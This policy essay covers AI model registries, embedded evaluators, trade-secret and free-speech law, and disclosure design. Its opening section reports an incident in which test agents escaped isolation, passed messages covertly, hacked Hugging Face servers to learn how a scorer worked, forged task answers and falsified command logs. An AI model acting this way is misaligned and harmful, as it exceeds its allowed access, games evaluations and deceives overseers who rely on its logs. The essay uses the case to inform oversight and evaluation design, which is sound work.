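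AI models don't always behave better when they know they are being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 knew they were taking a test, and broke out of the test environment partly to find out how the scoring worked.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with its usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents that should have been isolated from one another got onto the internet from 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

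There had been warnings since late May, when an internal team saw agents reach the internet. On 27 June a monitoring alert led staff to agents passing each other messages through a shared software store, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop. In early July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of that store. It fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July.

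About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. New York's quarterly summaries would cover such a model. But even if the law had already applied, the summary for April to June would not have been due until 30 July, more than two weeks after the attack. A regulator that wanted earlier notice would have to require an entry when a company first runs a model with tools, whether or not the company plans to sell it.

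Most of what the public knows about the agents' motives comes from outsiders. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR staff and one from Redwood after six days at OpenAI, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They had worked out how to forge the right answers, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

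The investigators at first had two days and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they questioned how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts, it invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for the agents' message board. To check for missing transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked among the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the messages. An official could check a company's test records the same way, by taking a sample from one source and looking for it in another.

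The extra access also changed the findings. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project until their third visit, when they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the cheating.

In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7 per cent, an agent had faked records so that it appeared to run one command when it had run another. These were small and obvious trials, though METR could not rule out subtler ones. The technical schemes for checking training and testing rely heavily on logs, and their designers mostly worry about a dishonest company. A regulator also has to consider that an honest company's model may falsify the logs, and should ask for logs from machines that the model can't reach.

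The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI (2026) had deactivated and encrypted it, which was sensible for security but prevented anybody from reproducing the behaviour. They also had too much text to read, so they gave most of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires being able to run every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and searches of the training data. The investigators had good transcripts and talked to nine researchers, but they could not run every model or search the training data. A registry rule could at least require companies to preserve the weights after a serious incident and let an approved investigator run them in a secure setting.

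### Who could do the testing

Government institutes have the best claim to independence because no developer pays them, but they have had worse access to models. The EU, for example, waited a long time for Mythos. American agencies may get 30 days with a model that a developer volunteers, which is enough to test the finished product but not to study its training or how the company uses it internally. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator that also promotes deeper access, warned in May that without such access governments may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control.

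Accredited auditors would suit the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028, but nobody has yet settled what qualifications they would need. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) focuses on assessing companies' safety and security practices. Large consulting firms could supply enough auditors. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But an auditor that also sells its client's product has an obvious reason to be lenient. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

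The third possibility is to have evaluators work inside the laboratories. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-level access, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware and offices. They also have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can dispute the redactions in public. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, has less access and needs approval to publish.

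OpenAI's agreements, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. A fourth firm, Goodfire, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo, for example, can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

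Employees may also be nervous about talking. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for mishandling sensitive information, and that two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the laboratories, and holds only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR's record is better than this suggests. Months before the Hugging Face attack became public, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) judged, based on non-public information from four companies, that their internal agents could plausibly start small rogue operations. METR also took no payment for investigating that attack, though it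 accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth of them.

The point about authority is much harder to answer, because an evaluator that needs another invitation is in a weak position. In its report on Hugging Face, METR admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgement calls on drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave.

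A regulator could fix part of this by choosing the evaluators itself, giving them a legal right of access, and charging the companies, as New York plans to do for its register. It would still have to find enough evaluators. Six at each of ten companies would be 60 people, nearly half the current staff of the EU's AI Office.

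## Trade secrets, public access and challenges by competitors

An evaluator inside a laboratory can promise to keep the company's secrets, but competitors and people who want to attack the model can read a public registry. Legislators therefore have to decide which fields of the registry to publish, and in the United States property and free-speech law limit their choice.

### What each field gives away

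Competitors can calculate some secret fields from published ones. For example, anybody can estimate training compute, active parameters or training tokens from the other two. If a regulator published that a model had 10^12 active parameters and was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but withheld the token count, competitors would know it was about 5 × 10^13. Reinforcement learning makes the estimate less accurate, but officials should still consider all three numbers together when deciding which to publish.

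| Field | What a competitor could learn | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | The cost of serving customers | Very little |
| Training data | Which sources to buy or collect | Which public sources to tamper with |
| Training compute | The company's budget and efficiency | Very little |
| Hardware and its location | Capacity for the next model | Where to break in |
| Failed safety tests | Weaknesses to mention to customers | Which kinds of attack work |
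| Planned release | When to launch or cut prices | Very little |

The parameter count is probably more useful to a competitor than the compute figure. A competitor could use it to estimate what each answer costs the developer and how far the developer could cut its prices.

How much disclosing training data harms a company depends on how detailed the disclosure is. Elon Musk's company xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). But *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) points out that a company can disclose that it filters its data without explaining how. Companies also have a reason to keep their sources from copyright owners, who would search a list of them for grounds to sue.

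Failed tests are the hardest field to handle. If a company reports that its model gave forbidden help in 2 per cent of attempts, that tells customers something important, but it also tells an attacker to expect about 50 tries. Publishing the prompts that worked would give the attacker a method. Developers might also train later models on those prompts, which would spoil the test.

A planned release date is valuable to competitors only until the launch. Even New York's bare list of developers reveals a little time-sensitive information, because competitors may infer from a new name that a company has begun a training run above the threshold.

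### What companies publish without being forced

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a yearly academic project that scores AI companies on 100 kinds of information, giving one point for each kind they disclose. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. Seven submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered information on the other six with help from AI agents. Companies could clarify their practices before the scores became final.

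The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

The average had been 58 in 2024. Part of the drop came from the researchers rewriting the questions and adding companies, but some of it reflected less disclosure. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies, published its training compute in 2024 and withheld it in 2025.

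Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. The first two are standard fields in the registry proposals, so a registry would add the most information where voluntary disclosure is weakest. Companies published more about safety tests, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them. The index gives companies credit for disclosing a figure, but that credit doesn't show that the figure is true.

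### Monsanto and the promise of secrecy

American law on publishing what companies file with a regulator starts with a dispute over pesticides. In 1978 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disclose much of the health, safety and environmental data that companies filed to register pesticides, and use one company's data when assessing a competitor's application. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on its data, sued, arguing that the government was taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

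In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property. Whether disclosure amounted to a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it filed:

- Before October 1972 the law neither promised secrecy nor ruled out disclosure, so Monsanto had no claim.
- From then until September 1978 the law promised to protect data that companies marked as trade secrets. Disclosing that data could be a taking.
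- After September 1978 the law itself warned companies that the EPA might disclose their data. Monsanto had filed anyway, in exchange for the right to sell pesticides, so it had no claim.

Even for the middle period, the Court would not block disclosure, because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards.

A legislature that wants to publish AI filings should therefore say so before companies file. If New York published risk summaries that companies had already filed in confidence, it might have to pay for any trade secrets in them, but it could publish future summaries with much less risk. The argument is weaker for a rule that also covers models already on sale, because their makers can no longer choose to stay out of the market.

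The 1978 pesticide law made health and safety test data available to the public but generally kept manufacturing processes secret, unless the EPA found that disclosure was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. It also barred the EPA from giving data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. An AI registry could likewise publish test results and withhold training methods. Barring particular readers from the registry would work badly, because anyone with access could share the data.

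Solicitor General Rex Lee (1984) noted in the US government's brief that all safety data filed for a new food additive was open to the public, and that competitors could then sell copies without seeking approval.

### Public-records requests after Argus Leader

A journalist can request an unpublished filing from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, used the act to ask how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. The act exempts confidential commercial information, but courts had long applied that exemption only if disclosure would cause "substantial competitive harm".

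The Supreme Court dropped that condition in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the ruling, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. The Court left open whether the promise is necessary. Justice Breyer, partly dissenting, would also have required that disclosure cause genuine harm to the owner's business. He objected that without this requirement, a company and an agency could withhold information from the public whenever both wished to.

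His objection applies strongly to a federal AI registry. If developers kept their compute figures private and the agency promised secrecy, the public could not obtain even a ten-year-old figure that was useless to competitors. Journalists could not rely on records requests to get these figures, so Congress would have to write any publication duty into the statute.

States have their own public-records laws. California and New York both exempt internal-risk summaries from theirs. California also exempts incident reports, but its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised report on incidents every year, starting in 2027.

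### xAI against California

California's AB 2013, which is separate from the state's frontier safety act, has required developers since January 2026 to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including who owns the datasets, how large they are, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information. The law applies to systems released since 2022 and has no exception for trade secrets.

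xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025. It published a short summary the next day, which it described as revealing no trade secrets, but argued that full compliance would. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes. xAI had not shown that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive, and the judge could not protect a secret that the company described only in general terms.

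This is awkward for a company, which has to describe a secret to defend it. But courts can receive such evidence under seal, so xAI may still be able to prove this part of its case. Hattingh doubts that a summary as general as those from OpenAI and Anthropic would reveal a trade secret, though he accepts that disclosure to regulators alone might serve some of the public interest.

xAI's free-speech argument came closer to succeeding. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would need a compelling reason and a closely fitted rule. California calls the summaries factual product information, which would face a much easier test. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports a relaxed test too, on the ground that such laws help users make informed decisions.

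Judge Bernal applied an intermediate test because he considered the summaries probably commercial speech. Under that test, the state must show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but that was not enough to suspend the law.

On 18 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. By 28 November the court had not published a decision, and the law remained in force.

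The appeal concerns only whether to suspend AB 2013 temporarily, but a broad ruling for xAI could threaten the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains. Those laws are easier to defend than AB 2013 in some respects, because preventing mass deaths is a stronger reason for disclosure than helping shoppers, and because California and New York allow companies to leave out trade secrets.

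Judge Bernal also distinguished between making a company address the public and making it report to the government. New York's confidential summaries may therefore be safer from this kind of challenge than the safety frameworks that companies must publish themselves. A registry could likewise have companies file with an agency, which would then publish the entries under its own name.

### Who checks the redactions

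California's safety act lets a developer redact parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full version for five years, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). Martinez (2025) notes that this right applies only to published documents, so it does not allow companies to redact what they send to the state.

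*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) warns that developers may use such exceptions to avoid accountability. The five-year rule partly addresses this, since an investigator can later compare the redacted and unredacted versions. But someone has to suspect an improper redaction first, and readers can't see what was removed. An AI regulator would handle so few entries that it could review every redaction before publication, much as the EU's chemicals agency rules on confidentiality claims.

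### Three ways to publish

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^12 active parameters on 5 × 10^13 tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but reports only 10^26.

Under full publication, any reader could recalculate the compute from the parameters and tokens and see that the reported figure was wrong. To hide the lie, the developer would have to falsify another field as well, for example by reporting a third of the actual number of parameters. Competitors might doubt that number, because a model's price and speed give some idea of its size. Outsiders could also repeat the safety tests if the entry included the questions. But a developer forced to publish everything has a strong incentive to write less down, and attackers can read the entry too.

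In a registry with a confidential tier, officials see everything and the public sees a summary. If the summary showed only that a model exceeded the 10^26 threshold, outsiders would not notice errors in the filing. They could still check that the model was listed, that its version number matched the product, and that the service had not changed since a certain date. The EU's list of models would work roughly like this if the Commission published it, because the law protects trade secrets.

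Two additions would make a confidential tier more useful. The regulator could state beside each field whether it had received the information, examined the evidence or tested the model. It could also publish a hash of the confidential filing, so that if the filing later came out in court, anyone could check whether it had been altered.

Delayed publication would keep the compute, parameters and token count secret for, say, two years. By then, gains in efficiency would probably let a competitor match the model with far less compute, so the old figures would be worth much less. Publication would expose the false figure in the example, but perhaps only after the developer had withdrawn the model. Delayed publication would deter lying only if officials could still penalize the developer then.

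Some information should never be released automatically after a set delay. Advice on making a pathogen remains dangerous, and a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards may also work on its successor. A developer may also reuse the same data for years. Delayed publication suits the three numbers best, while a registry could publish model names, versions and failure rates immediately.

### Competitors as checkers

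Other frontier laboratories are better qualified than almost anyone else to judge a developer's claims. Their engineers know roughly how much compute a given level of performance requires, and they can buy access to the developer's model and test it. They also gain if a competitor loses customers over a false claim.

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Each found weaknesses in the other's models. But the exchange was voluntary, and each company knew the other would publish too. *Wired* reported the same month that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its models for breaking Anthropic's terms of service, though Anthropic would still allow safety testing. A competitor that needs its rival's permission to test is a poor substitute for an inspector, so a registry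 law that relied on competitors would have to protect their right to test.

Competitors can check only what customers can access. They could show that a listed model had changed without an amended entry, or that it failed a test its maker claimed it passed. They could not count a rival's training runs, read its logs or examine a model that it used only internally. Former employees might know about such things, but a laboratory that used their knowledge would risk a lawsuit. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer over trade secrets.

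Competitors have a reason to look for faults in each other's filings because they gain when a rival is found at fault, but this also makes their complaints unreliable. A company can write a complaint in an afternoon, while its rival's engineers may need weeks to answer it and may have to reveal how their model works. If 15 companies each complained about every other company once a year, officials would receive 210 complaints annually. Handling them would occupy more than four full-time staff if each complaint took a week's work.

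Companies are just as likely to complain too little. With so few of them, each may keep quiet about the others because it expects a complaint in return. A lack of complaints would then be poor evidence that the entries were accurate.

For a fee, a company can challenge a competitor's advertisement before the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body in the United States. The advertiser must produce its evidence, but it can show trade secrets to the division alone and give the challenger a summary. An AI regulator could copy this procedure and require each complaint to identify the registry field it disputes and include evidence. The regulator should also have the power to correct entries, which the FDA lacks in disputes over drug patent listings.

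Competitors might also be able to sue over a false summary. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, but a legislative analysis that Popular AI cites named California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely means of enforcement. That law allows suits by businesses that have lost money to an unfair practice. A competitor would have to prove its loss, which would be difficult if customers never read the summaries.

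### Collusion and the advantage of incumbents

The antitrust risk of legally required filings comes from what competitors learn about each other afterwards, since filing with a regulator is not itself an agreement between them. If each laboratory could see the others' planned training runs and release dates, they could all slow down or keep their prices high without ever meeting. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that concrete makers actually charged, hoping to help buyers. Prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, and economists who studied the case attributed the rise to easier coordination between the makers.

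Plans belong in the confidential tier until the model's release, because they reveal what a company will do next. Publishing the results of finished safety tests carries much less risk. Laboratories that pool figures before filing could do so through an independent trustee, as chemical companies can.

Another objection is that registration protects established companies. They have lawyers to complete the forms and can lobby over what the forms require, while a newcomer has to take scarce staff time for both. The objection is strongest where customers are barred from buying unregistered models, because a delay in registration would keep a newcomer out of the market.

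Supporters can reply that the thresholds exclude small companies. For companies above the thresholds, the paperwork that the Commerce Department expected under its abandoned rule would have cost very little compared with a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. The transparency index also provides little evidence that only the largest companies can afford disclosure. AI21 Labs and Writer, both far smaller than Google or Meta, finished in the top three with IBM. Wan and colleagues attribute differences between companies mostly to how much each prioritizes transparency.

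The reply is convincing for a form but less so for audits and outside testing, which cost much more and may cost a small laboratory nearly as much as a large one. A confidential tier also withholds the leading laboratories' figures from newcomers, who have the most to learn from those figures, so delayed publication would be fairer to newcomers. New York could reduce the burden further by dividing its costs among companies according to revenue, so that a company just above the $500 million threshold would pay less than Google.
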